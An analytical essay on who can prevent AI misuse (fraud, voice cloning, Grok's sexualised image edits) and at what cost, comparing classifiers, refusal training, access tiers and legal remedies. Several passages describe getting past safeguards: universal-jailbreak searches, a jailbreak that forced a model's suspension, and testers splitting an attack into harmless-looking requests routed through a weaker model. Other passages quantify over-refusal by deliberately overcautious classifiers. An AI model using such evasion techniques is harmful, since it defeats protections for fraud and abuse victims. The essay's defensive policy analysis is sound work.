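For a new and dangerous ability, *s* may therefore start near zero and rise within a year. Suppose attacks using a closed model would do $10 million of harm a year, and a safeguard that costs $1 million a year blocks half of them. If nobody can switch for the first six months, the safeguard prevents $2.5 million of harm for $500,000. If 80% of blocked attackers can switch after that, it prevents only $500,000 of harm in the next six months and breaks even. The delay can also be valuable if people use it to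 repair the software that attackers would have targeted.

A fake kidnapping call needs only a few seconds of a convincing voice, so the caller doesn't need the newest model. Once an open-weight tool is good enough, it matters very little whether it lags the newest models by four months or even ten. The caller's willingness to install it matters much more, and a professional fraudster is more likely to make that effort than a casual harasser.

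## What developers can do and what it costs

The developer in the voice-clone example has only one precaution available, a $1 million consent check, but real developers can act at many points, from choosing training data to deciding who may use the finished model. The most detailed cost figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes tests of its own safeguards. Other companies may do much less to prevent misuse, like most of the voice-cloning services Consumer Reports examined.

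### Filtering training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training text so that the model never learns it. Only the developer can do this, and it has to happen before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that such filtering gives open-weight language models tamper-resistant safeguards. Most other safeguards get a model to withhold what it has learned, and further training can reverse that. With filtering, a misuser has to recognise that he needs the missing material and find it before he can train the model on it or paste it into a request. Filtering therefore probably hinders novices more than experts.

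Filtering out virology papers, however, also makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers, and the developer can't restore the knowledge for vetted users without more training. Filtering is useful only against misuse that depends on rare knowledge. It can't stop a model that writes polite bank letters from writing fraudulent ones, or a model that clones a narrator's voice from cloning the voice of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, because no set of documents or recordings teaches only the harmful use.

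### Refusal training

Developers also train models on examples of requests they should decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes tests on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in practice. The model's responses to harmful requests were harmless 94.67% of the time through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, and 99.53% of the time on the claude.ai chat site, where Anthropic adds standing instructions. The model wrongly refused none of the sensitive but acceptable requests through the API and 0.34% of them on the site.

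The instructions cut failures from about one in 19 to one in 210 and added about three wrong refusals per thousand. A deployer can write similar instructions for its own product, so this is one of the cheapest precautions available.

Anthropic graded strictly, and many of these failures were answers about illegal drugs in which the model refused the request but then gave detailed safety advice. But the model did worse in long conversations than on single requests. In simulated conversations about child safety, it behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases through the API, against 100% on the site. The test requests were also either clearly harmful or clearly acceptable, so they left out the harder cases in between.

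Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports tests run without the extra safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with honest security tasks and with dual-use ones, which are useful for both attack and defence. It also refused malicious requests least often. The two results are probably connected, since a model that helps defenders when their intent is unclear will also help some attackers.

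### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Whoever hosts the model can run one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

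*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both refusals and computation by screening conversations with a small probe first. The probe reads numbers the model computes internally and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. It needed 3.5% as much extra computation as the previous generation. If that generation added roughly 23.7% to running costs, the new system adds less than 1%. Testers found no universal jailbreak (a technique that works across all kinds of request) that could get answers to all eight test questions in even half the normal detail.

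Classifiers that cover more topics also affect more legitimate use. Anthropic had long used classifiers against a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced much broader ones in June 2026, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. The new classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions. Anthropic said it had deliberately made them too cautious so that it could release the model sooner.

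In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. The API blocks them unless the customer arranges a fallback, according to the system card for Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). A fallback makes mistakes less harmful, because a wrongly flagged user gets the weaker model's answer instead of none. It also gives misusers little they didn't already have. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no advantage over Opus 4.8 for hacking.

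Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further 55% fall in blocks of all kinds in early tests of the next version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, many of the earlier blocks protected nobody. But not every block that disappeared was a mistake, because some of the first reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for flaws in source code.

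Robustness is harder to measure than refusals. Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to the model under a US export control directive. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, and that a new classifier stops it in over 99% of cases. The models were back by 1 July, after honest users had lost access for more than two weeks because of one weakness.

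The later Fable 5.1 did well in outside tests that Anthropic arranged. In one, an automated attacker tried to get useful information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded with two, both dual-use.

### Identity checks and tiered access

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. As *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Developers often can't tell what a user intends, and this approach lets them check who the user is instead, which is easier.

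The split also gives a rough measure of how much capability the safeguards take away. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than Mythos, though chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap. A loss of this size matters far more to a professional network tester than to a novelist.

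Verification also burdens applicants for Mythos, who have to complete the paperwork and wait. An independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company. In September 2026, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Verification is also a poor guide to what an approved employee will do, or who might steal her password.

A developer can instead sell a narrower service. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code for flaws. Pogorelec notes that enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. They get help defending their code without getting unrestricted use of the model.

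### Monitoring, account bans and watermarks

An attack spread over many requests from one account may be visible only when the requests are viewed together. To catch such attacks, Anthropic decided in June to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Customers still give up privacy, which matters a good deal to a bank or a hospital.

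By September, Anthropic had changed its approach after customer feedback. It was building a system in which businesses keep the data on their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic gave up some monitoring in the meantime, which suggests that the loss of privacy from retention was large.

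Banning accounts costs the company little, but bans are weak on their own because a banned misuser can open another account. Anthropic reports that people who copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make each new account harder to get, so the two measures work better together.

A provenance mark helps people recognise harmful material as AI-generated, but doesn't stop anyone from making it. In July 2026, Anthropic and 190 others signed an EU code of practice on AI-generated content. Anthropic now adds an invisible statistical watermark to text from its new models, which it says has no practical effect on quality. Marking text therefore has little downside, but it is also of little immediate benefit to a fraud victim, because only certain organisations, such as regulators, police and news media, can use the detector so far, and the mark contains no information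 about the user. It would be more useful if email services could check for the mark automatically.

### Staged or withheld release

A developer can also limit a model to a few users at first, or not release it at all. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders under its Project Glasswing, then released a model of the same class to the public two months later, in June 2026. The delay gave Anthropic time to build classifiers, but other users had to wait for access.

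Developers can partly substitute cautious safeguards for a delayed release. Anthropic could have waited longer for more precise classifiers, but users would have had no access to the model in the meantime. By its own figures, releasing early with crude classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Crude safeguards therefore seem to burden users less than a long delay, provided they work. When they failed, Anthropic could still withdraw the model because it had kept the weights (the trained parameters) to itself.

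### Safeguards after open release

An open-weight developer gives up that option. Once the weights are public, most of these precautions stay in place only if each user or host chooses to keep them.

| Precaution | Who can apply it | After the weights are public | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developer | Largely survives | Knowledge lost to all users |
| Refusal training | Developer | Users can train it away | Wrong refusals |
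| Classifiers | Whoever hosts the model | Users can leave them out | Computation, wrong blocks |
| Identity checks, tiered access | Whoever hosts the model | Users can avoid them | Delay, exclusion |
| Monitoring and bans | Whoever hosts the model | Users can avoid them | Privacy, wrong bans |
| Provenance marks | Developer or host | Users can usually switch them off | Running a detector |
| Staged or withheld release | Developer | Too late | Lost use for everyone |

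Some of these safeguards are still worth having. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can run classifiers around it, and a casual misuser may prefer that service to installing the model himself. But only filtering the training data does much to hinder someone who runs his own copy. An open-weight developer's most important decisions are therefore what to leave out of the training data and whether to release the model.

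Closed models have a similar problem because someone might steal the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards. Computer security is therefore also a precaution against misuse, though it is aimed more at governments than at telephone fraudsters.

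### Fixed costs and small developers

Filtering data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and building a classifier cost roughly the same however many people use the model. Computing costs rise with each request, and the cost of identity checks rises with each customer. A small developer can afford the costs that rise with use, since they are low when it has little traffic, but it has difficulty covering the fixed costs.

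Suppose a classifier costs $2 million a year to build and maintain. A company with 10 million users pays 20 cents per user, while a company with 100,000 users pays $20. The voice-cloning service in the earlier example, with 100,000 subscribers and $500,000 of fraud a year, could not justify the expense even if the classifier stopped all the fraud. It could justify buying a ready-made consent check at that example's price of $1.50 per subscriber.

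Small companies can therefore do a lot by sharing safeguards. They can build on a hosted model whose developer already runs classifiers, or buy a check from a specialist. Outside testing may also be affordable. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that tested Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable's safeguards. At an assumed $300 an hour, that would cost about $22,000.

If courts expected every small developer to match Anthropic's efforts to prevent misuse, many of those developers would waste money. Courts should still expect some precautions from them, because misusers blocked by large companies could move to small ones.

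### The cost of wrong refusals

Computation appears in a developer's accounts, but most of the cost of a wrong refusal falls on the user. Let *c* be the cost of running a request and *k* the proportion that a safeguard adds to it. Let *r* be the share of requests that the safeguard wrongly refuses and *v* the value that a user loses with each one. Refusals cost more than computation when

*rv* > *kc*

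The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to running costs and wrongly refused at most about 0.38% of requests, so the refusals cost more than the added computing if an answer was worth more than about 62 times what it cost to run. For a request that costs two cents to run, that is $1.25. If the newer system adds 0.8% to running costs and wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, the threshold falls to about 16 times, or 32 cents. Help with a contract or a broken program is usually worth that much, though a joke about a cat may not be.

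Refusals account for even more of the cost when classifiers are as broad as Fable 5's. Suppose the classifiers add 1% to running costs and interrupt 5% of sessions, nearly all of them from honest users. If each interrupted user loses more than a fifth of what the session costs to run, refusals cost more than the added computation. Even with a fallback model, many users would lose more than that.

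Most refusals probably affect honest people, because misusers are rare. If one request in 100,000 is malicious and a classifier refuses 50 in 100,000, at least 49 of those 50 come from honest users. The average refusal rate also doesn't show how unevenly refusals are distributed. A biology classifier could refuse a virologist's requests every day but may never refuse an accountant's.

The voice-clone example has so far left out losses to legitimate users. If the deployer vets accounts, $6 million of harm remains. Adding the developer's consent check costs $1 million and reduces the harm to $3 million, for a net saving of $2 million. The check is therefore worthwhile unless legitimate users lose more than $2 million of value from it, in which case the deployer should act alone.

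Customers in the example make 10 million clones a year. If the check wrongly blocks 0.05% of those clones, that is 5,000 a year. Users would have to lose an average of $400 per blocked clone to use up the $2 million. At an error rate of 1%, an average loss of $20 would be enough, and at 5%, $4.

Delaying users can cost as much as blocking them. If proving consent takes 30 seconds and people value their time at $24 an hour, the check costs 20 cents per clone. Over 10 million clones, that uses up the whole $2 million, even if the check blocks no one. If the developer instead checked each voice only once, and customers cloned 100,000 different voices, the checks would cost $20,000.

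A liable developer may overlook losses that fall on its users, as with wrongly closed accounts. Suppose the check costs users $2.5 million in value but costs the developer only $300,000 in lost sales. A developer that had to pay for all the remaining fraud would still run the check, because it would avoid $3 million in damages at a total cost of $1.3 million, including the lost sales. Society would be $500,000 better off without the check.

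### What a request reveals

Developers can prevent misuse with the fewest wrongful refusals when the harm is clear from the request itself. Requests for child sexual abuse material are the clearest case. In Anthropic's child-safety tests of single requests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to at least 99.9% of harmful requests and wrongly refused at most 0.17% of acceptable ones.

Dual-use requests are harder, but some contain clues about who is making them. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that programmers write, but not in the compiled version that customers run. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the developer can often tell them apart without judging their intentions. The rule still blocks some honest researchers who study other companies' software.

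Some requests contain no sign of the harmful purpose they serve. Testers at Trajectory Labs never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in each of four sessions they produced one with help from a weaker model. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked the requests that stated the overall aim, and the model received only requests that looked harmless. A stricter classifier could have stopped these sessions only by also blocking a great deal of ordinary programming.

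Much fraud is like this, including phishing emails. A request for a friendly email about an unpaid invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice exists.

Developers have a better chance of stopping misuse of voice cloning, because they can require consent from the person whose voice is being cloned. The script alone reveals little, since a daughter crying and apologising to her mother could come from a radio play. An actress could record her consent in a minute, but the man who telephoned Del Mastro would have had to fake her daughter's.

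## What deployers and platforms can do and what it costs

Deployers and platforms usually know less than the developer about how a model works, but more about what people do with it. For example, a model's developer can't tell whether a request for a friendly email about an unpaid invoice is honest, but an accounting service built on the model often can, because it holds the customer's invoices.

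### What each party can see

A deployer knows what its product is for, so it can spot requests that don't belong there. It may also know the customer's name, payment card and history, and it can read a request alongside earlier files and messages. A platform can see which account posted a picture or recording, how fast it is spreading and how many people have complained, though it usually can't see how it was made. A money-transfer company doesn't hear the cloned voice used in a scam, but it may notice when a customer who has never sent cash to a stranger does so twice in one day.

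Deployers can use this knowledge most cheaply by removing features their product doesn't need. A dental surgery's booking assistant doesn't need to edit photographs, so its deployer can switch that feature off and lose nothing. Doing the same would cost the deployer of a general-purpose chatbot more, because some of its customers edit photographs for good reasons.

Narrow features also make vetting accounts cheaper. Suppose a deployer has 100,000 customers, ten of them fraudsters, and an identity check costs $2. Checking everyone costs $200,000, or $20,000 per fraudster even if the check catches all ten. If only 5,000 customers want the feature that the fraudsters need, checking only them costs $10,000, or $1,000 per fraudster.

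Limits on volume work well against spam. A cap of 200 messages a day would hardly affect a plumber messaging customers, but someone who wants to send 100,000 in a day would need 500 accounts. A cap does much less against a fake kidnapping call or a faked nude picture, because one is enough to do the harm.

Platforms can also search for harmful material. They can find copies of pictures already identified as unlawful by comparing digital fingerprints, which is cheap and accurate. This works less well against generative AI, which can make a new picture every time, so platforms also need classifiers that judge unfamiliar pictures. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is unlawful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 0.1% of lawful pictures. Out of 10 million pictures, it finds 950 of the 1,000 unlawful ones and flags about 10,000 lawful ones. Paying people 50 cents to check each flag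 would cost about $5,500, or less than $6 per unlawful picture found, which seems well worth the money.

Real figures are scarce, but Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes some from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. In July 2026, xAI told a Texas court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The figures don't show how much abuse the company missed or how many suspensions were mistakes.

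A report's usefulness also depends on what it includes. One plaintiff alleges that xAI reported her abuser but sent only the original photograph, and didn't respond when police asked for the generated images and his IP address. If so, the company paid to detect the abuse but wasted much of the benefit by withholding information it could have supplied very cheaply.

### The Grok image editor

In the Grok case, the same corporate group is the developer, deployer and platform. xAI trains Grok and offers it through an app, a website and the social network X. According to *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, SpaceX now operates both X and xAI, which it has renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence.

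Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted on the network. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes a button on X that sent any picture to Grok and a button in Grok that sent the edited version back to X. Users could also request images by writing to Grok's account on X. A stranger could therefore turn a woman's photograph into a picture of her in a bikini and show it to her followers within a minute or so.

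The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. The total doesn't show how many of the adults were real people who hadn't consented.

xAI and X added restrictions in stages. Around 9 January 2026, they limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that xAI blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". The companies later told the Amsterdam court that stringent safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January.

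The restrictions left gaps. On 16 January, The Guardian reported that it could still use Grok to make videos of real women stripping to bikinis and post them on X. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users warned that the subjects didn't consent. On 9 March, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. Days earlier, the companies' lawyers had denied that Grok allowed such images. All three organisations were looking for failures and none measured how often Grok refused, so the restrictions may still have prevented many images.

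### Lawsuits in opposite directions

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law, according to *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026). She says users had Grok make images of her in a bikini and a video in which someone drugs her before a sexual assault. She argues that xAI is responsible even though other people wrote the requests.

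In its defence, dated 29 October, the company denies liability. According to Claims Journal, it says it removed the images that broke its rules, including the video. It argues that the rest were so obviously artificial that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, and that it didn't determine what users asked for. Asato replies that the company admits to rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and to publishing the results from an account it controls. If she is right, its argument about users' requests is much weaker. The argument that the images were obviously artificial may succeed in privacy law, but it is a weak account of the harm, because a sexual image can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake, unlike a fake kidnapping call, which works only if the victim believes it.

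Virginia and Oregon sued the companies separately on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's allegation that most major developers designed their products to block sexualised images, while xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "assume good intent". The state also claims that limiting images to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. It alleges that X misled the public in January, because Grok's separate app and website still produced the images, and that the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded jailbreaks.

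Virginia and Oregon both allege that Musk's AI companies made misleading promises about safety. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards is an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This second claim matters because it could apply even to a company that made no promises about safety. Virginia law allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law up to $25,000. X's safety team responded that X and Grok prohibit the images at issue, that users deliberately got around the safeguards, and that the company has since tightened them.

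In July, xAI sued a user, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI accuses him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service, and wants him to cover its losses if his victims sue it.

Both the user and the company can be held responsible. Under the residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend, the user pays first and the company pays whatever the user can't. xAI's contract would pass its losses to the user, but xAI can collect only what the user owns. If xAI wins in London by arguing that users alone are responsible, victims will have to pursue people they often can't identify. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites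 testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made the images.

By early December, courts had ruled on injunctions and procedure but had not decided whether xAI owed damages in Asato's case or penalties in the two states' cases. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action brought by women or to move it to Texas.

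The fullest ruling on prevention came from an Amsterdam court on 26 March. xAI argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge ruled that xAI controls Grok's features and is therefore the "appropriate party" to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. He ordered xAI to stop generating undressed images of Dutch residents without their consent, and prohibited X from offering Grok while it generated such images. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. That cap is low enough that companies of this size could decide to pay it and carry on.

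### The cheapest fix for each feature

The Amsterdam judge's reasoning resembles the least-cost-avoider test, but he didn't compare costs. The table below roughly compares them for the features at issue. It leaves out the misusers, who could have stopped at no cost but mostly had little reason to.

| Feature | Who can fix it most cheaply | Precaution | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing people in photographs | xAI as developer | Refuse such edits | Edits of themselves or consenting models |
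| Instructions to assume good intent | xAI as deployer | Rewrite them | Some wrongly refused requests |
| Editing a stranger's post | X | Require the poster's permission | Some jokes and quick repairs |
| Publishing results in a public reply | xAI as deployer | Send them privately to the requester | Convenience |
| Sharing an edit with one click | X | Scan it first | A short delay |
| Free use | xAI as deployer | Require payment | Free access |

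Refusing requests to undress people is probably the best single precaution, because it protects people whether the request is made in the app, on the website or on X. If Virginia's claim about other developers is true, it suggests that this precaution is also affordable, and industry practice would count against xAI.

X knows who posted a photograph and who is asking to edit it, which a developer serving an outside app normally wouldn't know. If they are different people, consent is doubtful. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, describes a request by several attorneys general that X let users decide whether Grok may edit their content. This would cost little, but it works best if editing is off until a user allows it, because otherwise everyone has to find the setting. The setting also doesn't help someone whose former partner posted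 the picture.

Requiring payment is a weaker precaution. It makes users easier to trace, but it also stops honest people from using the editor for free. Offlimits said in March that it could produce unlawful images with both free and paid accounts.

Whether X or xAI should act matters less than it would if they had different owners, because their shared owner bears the costs of both and has a strong incentive to choose the cheaper fix. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's brief, SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for these and other legal claims. Spread over 3 million images, $500 million would be about $167 an image, which is probably far more than it costs to refuse to generate one.

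### Removal on notice and bans on tools

Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law, has required platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty covers AI-made images only if they show nudity or sexual acts and a reasonable viewer couldn't tell them from real ones. Many of the bikini pictures from Grok would therefore fall outside it.

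Removing an image after 48 hours can be too late to prevent most of its views. Suppose an image gets half its views in the first 12 hours, half of the rest in the next 12, and so on. Removing it after 48 hours would prevent only about 6% of the views, while removing it after six hours would prevent about 71%. The 48 hours also don't begin until the victim has found the image.

A platform may also respond to a report without reducing the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a complaint by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, who alleges that after she reported sexualised images of herself in January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

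The EU's ban on nudification apps targets the tool instead of the post. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted for such a ban on the day of the Amsterdam ruling. According to the European Commission, the ban, an addition to the EU's AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A ban can prevent an image before anyone sees it, including images that people would share only in private messages, where a duty to remove public posts is little use. But a blocked user may already have an open-weight image model and switch to that. Removal on notice works whichever tool made the image, so it is worth having both.

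Minnesota banned nudification tools on 1 August, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to stop the law, but a federal court refused to suspend it in July and again in September (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge left the question of free speech for later (Klasfeld, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, 2026). xAI has appealed.

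The dispute produced one of the few available figures on the burden of such a duty. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI disabled nudification for users in the state, and says its moderation of their image-editing requests rose by more than 10%. The number of additional requests affected depends on the starting rate. If xAI had been blocking 5% of requests, a 10% increase would raise that to 5.5%, or one more request in 200, and some of those would be requests that the law rightly stops.

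### Lawful speakers

When a platform removes a lawful post or a deployer refuses a lawful picture, the speaker bears a precaution cost. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI doesn't contest Minnesota's interest in banning the distribution of non-consensual nude images, but says the law also bans many images that the Constitution protects. Klasfeld notes that some free-speech groups also thought the wording went too far, so the argument isn't just self-interest. The state's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so a realistic edit that put a politician in running shorts might break the law.

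High penalties make the problem worse. Suppose an unlawful image does $10,000 of harm, a lawful one is worth $1 to the user, and the company earns ten cents from either. Blocking a type of request does more good than harm if more than about one in 10,000 is unlawful. A company that expects to pay $500,000 for every unlawful image would block that type of request even if only one in five million were unlawful. But if the state caught only one violation in 1,000, the company would expect to pay $500 and would block too little, because it would act only if more than one in 5,000 were unlawful. The effect of a penalty therefore depends as much on how often the state enforces it as on its size.

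Removal on notice is similarly biased toward taking down lawful posts. Suppose a platform gets 100 removal requests, ten of them mistaken or malicious, and it costs $5 to review each one properly. Reviewing them all costs $500, which is worthwhile if the ten lawful speakers would otherwise lose more than $50 each on average. But a platform that earns a few cents from a post has no financial reason to spend $5 reviewing a request to remove it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act adds to this bias because it protects platforms that remove material in good faith and doesn't require them to hear from the person who posted it.

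Appeals are a cheaper safeguard than full review. If 15 of the 100 posters appeal, the platform spends $75 instead of $500, and it hears from the people who care most. Intimate images should stay down during the appeal, since a few days' delay usually harms a lawful speaker much less than a few more days online would harm a victim.

In Hua and Spier's model, a platform audits its business users before they do harm. Payment firms can also act early by delaying suspicious transfers, but this can hold up honest customers' payments, such as rent. Some countries make payment firms share the losses from scams.

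### Independent deployers

Most deployers are independent of the developer and pay for each request they send through its API. The developer sees the requests, the answers and the deployer's standing instructions, but may know the end user only by an ID number, or not at all. The deployer knows its customers and often what they do with the answers, but it can't see what they ask other services for.

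Suppose a fraudster splits 100 requests evenly among 20 deployers that use the same model. Each deployer sees only five, which may look innocent. The developer receives all 100 but can't connect them unless the deployers pass on an identifier for each customer, such as a scrambled version of their email address. This costs deployers little, but it reduces every customer's privacy, and a fraudster who used a different email address with each deployer would defeat it.

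A developer and its deployers can divide the work by contract. The developer can require deployers to vet customers, keep logs, answer complaints and allow audits, and it can run a classifier for those too small to build one. The contract can also make one company cover the other's losses, but a small deployer may be unable to pay, so the developer still has good reason to check whom it supplies. The contract can't remove any claim a fraud victim has against either company, because she never signed it, and it usually can't remove a duty that a statute places on one of them. For example, a platform can hire another firm to handle removal requests, but it still has to meet the 48-hour deadline.

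The contract should also give each duty to the company that has the information to carry it out. When fraudsters split their requests among several deployers, each deployer sees only its own five requests, so none could comply with a developer's clause that made it responsible for catching them.

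## What potential victims and governments can do and what it costs

Some people will get past the developer's and deployer's safeguards, and others will run open-weight tools that neither company controls. Potential victims and governments can still reduce the harm. For example, a parent who gets a call from someone who sounds like their daughter can hang up and call her number. This works even against a perfect voice clone because it tests whether the caller has the daughter's phone. A password that the family agreed on in advance also works against a perfect clone, but judging the voice by ear doesn't.

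### Spotting fake voices and images

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. When 304 listeners heard a clone paired with the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have scored 50%. A mother might notice more about her daughter's voice than these strangers did, but during a scam call she would be listening in a panic.

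People may also be growing too suspicious of real recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 voice systems alongside genuine recordings. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but they accepted 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Some of the genuine recordings were new, which may explain part of the drop. The players were volunteers and mostly young. Müller has a position at Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

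False alarms matter because most calls that seem to come from frightened relatives are genuine. If one in 100 is fake and people judge them as well as Müller and Choong's players did, then out of 1,000 calls they would suspect about 7 of the 10 fakes and 355 of the 990 genuine ones. Someone who hung up on every suspicious voice would cut off about 50 real relatives for each scammer. Calling back is a more useful response to suspicion because it delays a genuine relative by only a minute.

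In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played scam scripts to 22 people, who correctly labelled only 37.5% of the clips as human or AI, which is worse than chance. The experiment was small and used stock AI voices instead of clones, so it is weak evidence that people do worse than guessing. But *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that unaided listeners are unreliable.

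Results for images vary more. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 people could tell real portraits from fakes 85.2% of the time. The fakes were made with the leading systems of July 2025. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on pictures chosen to be difficult, and they scored 54%.

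A little training can help people spot AI-generated images. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that untrained people of ordinary ability recognised only 30% or 31% of synthetic faces. About five minutes of training on typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, raised performance above chance. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a few practice examples raised people's accuracy on AI-generated images from 42% to 56%. But newer image generators make fewer of these mistakes, so people would have to keep retraining.

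Software may detect fakes better than people do. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports this for portraits, and the detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, though such detectors do worse on unfamiliar voice systems. Even at that accuracy, it would flag about six genuine calls for every fake in the example above, so a telephone company could use it to suggest a call-back but shouldn't use it to disconnect calls.

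### Training people to resist phishing

The best evidence on training concerns email. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, they received simulated phishing emails. Four of the five groups saw a training page if they clicked the link, while the control group saw an error message.

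Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 9.5% in relative terms. The wording of the email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others about 30%. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

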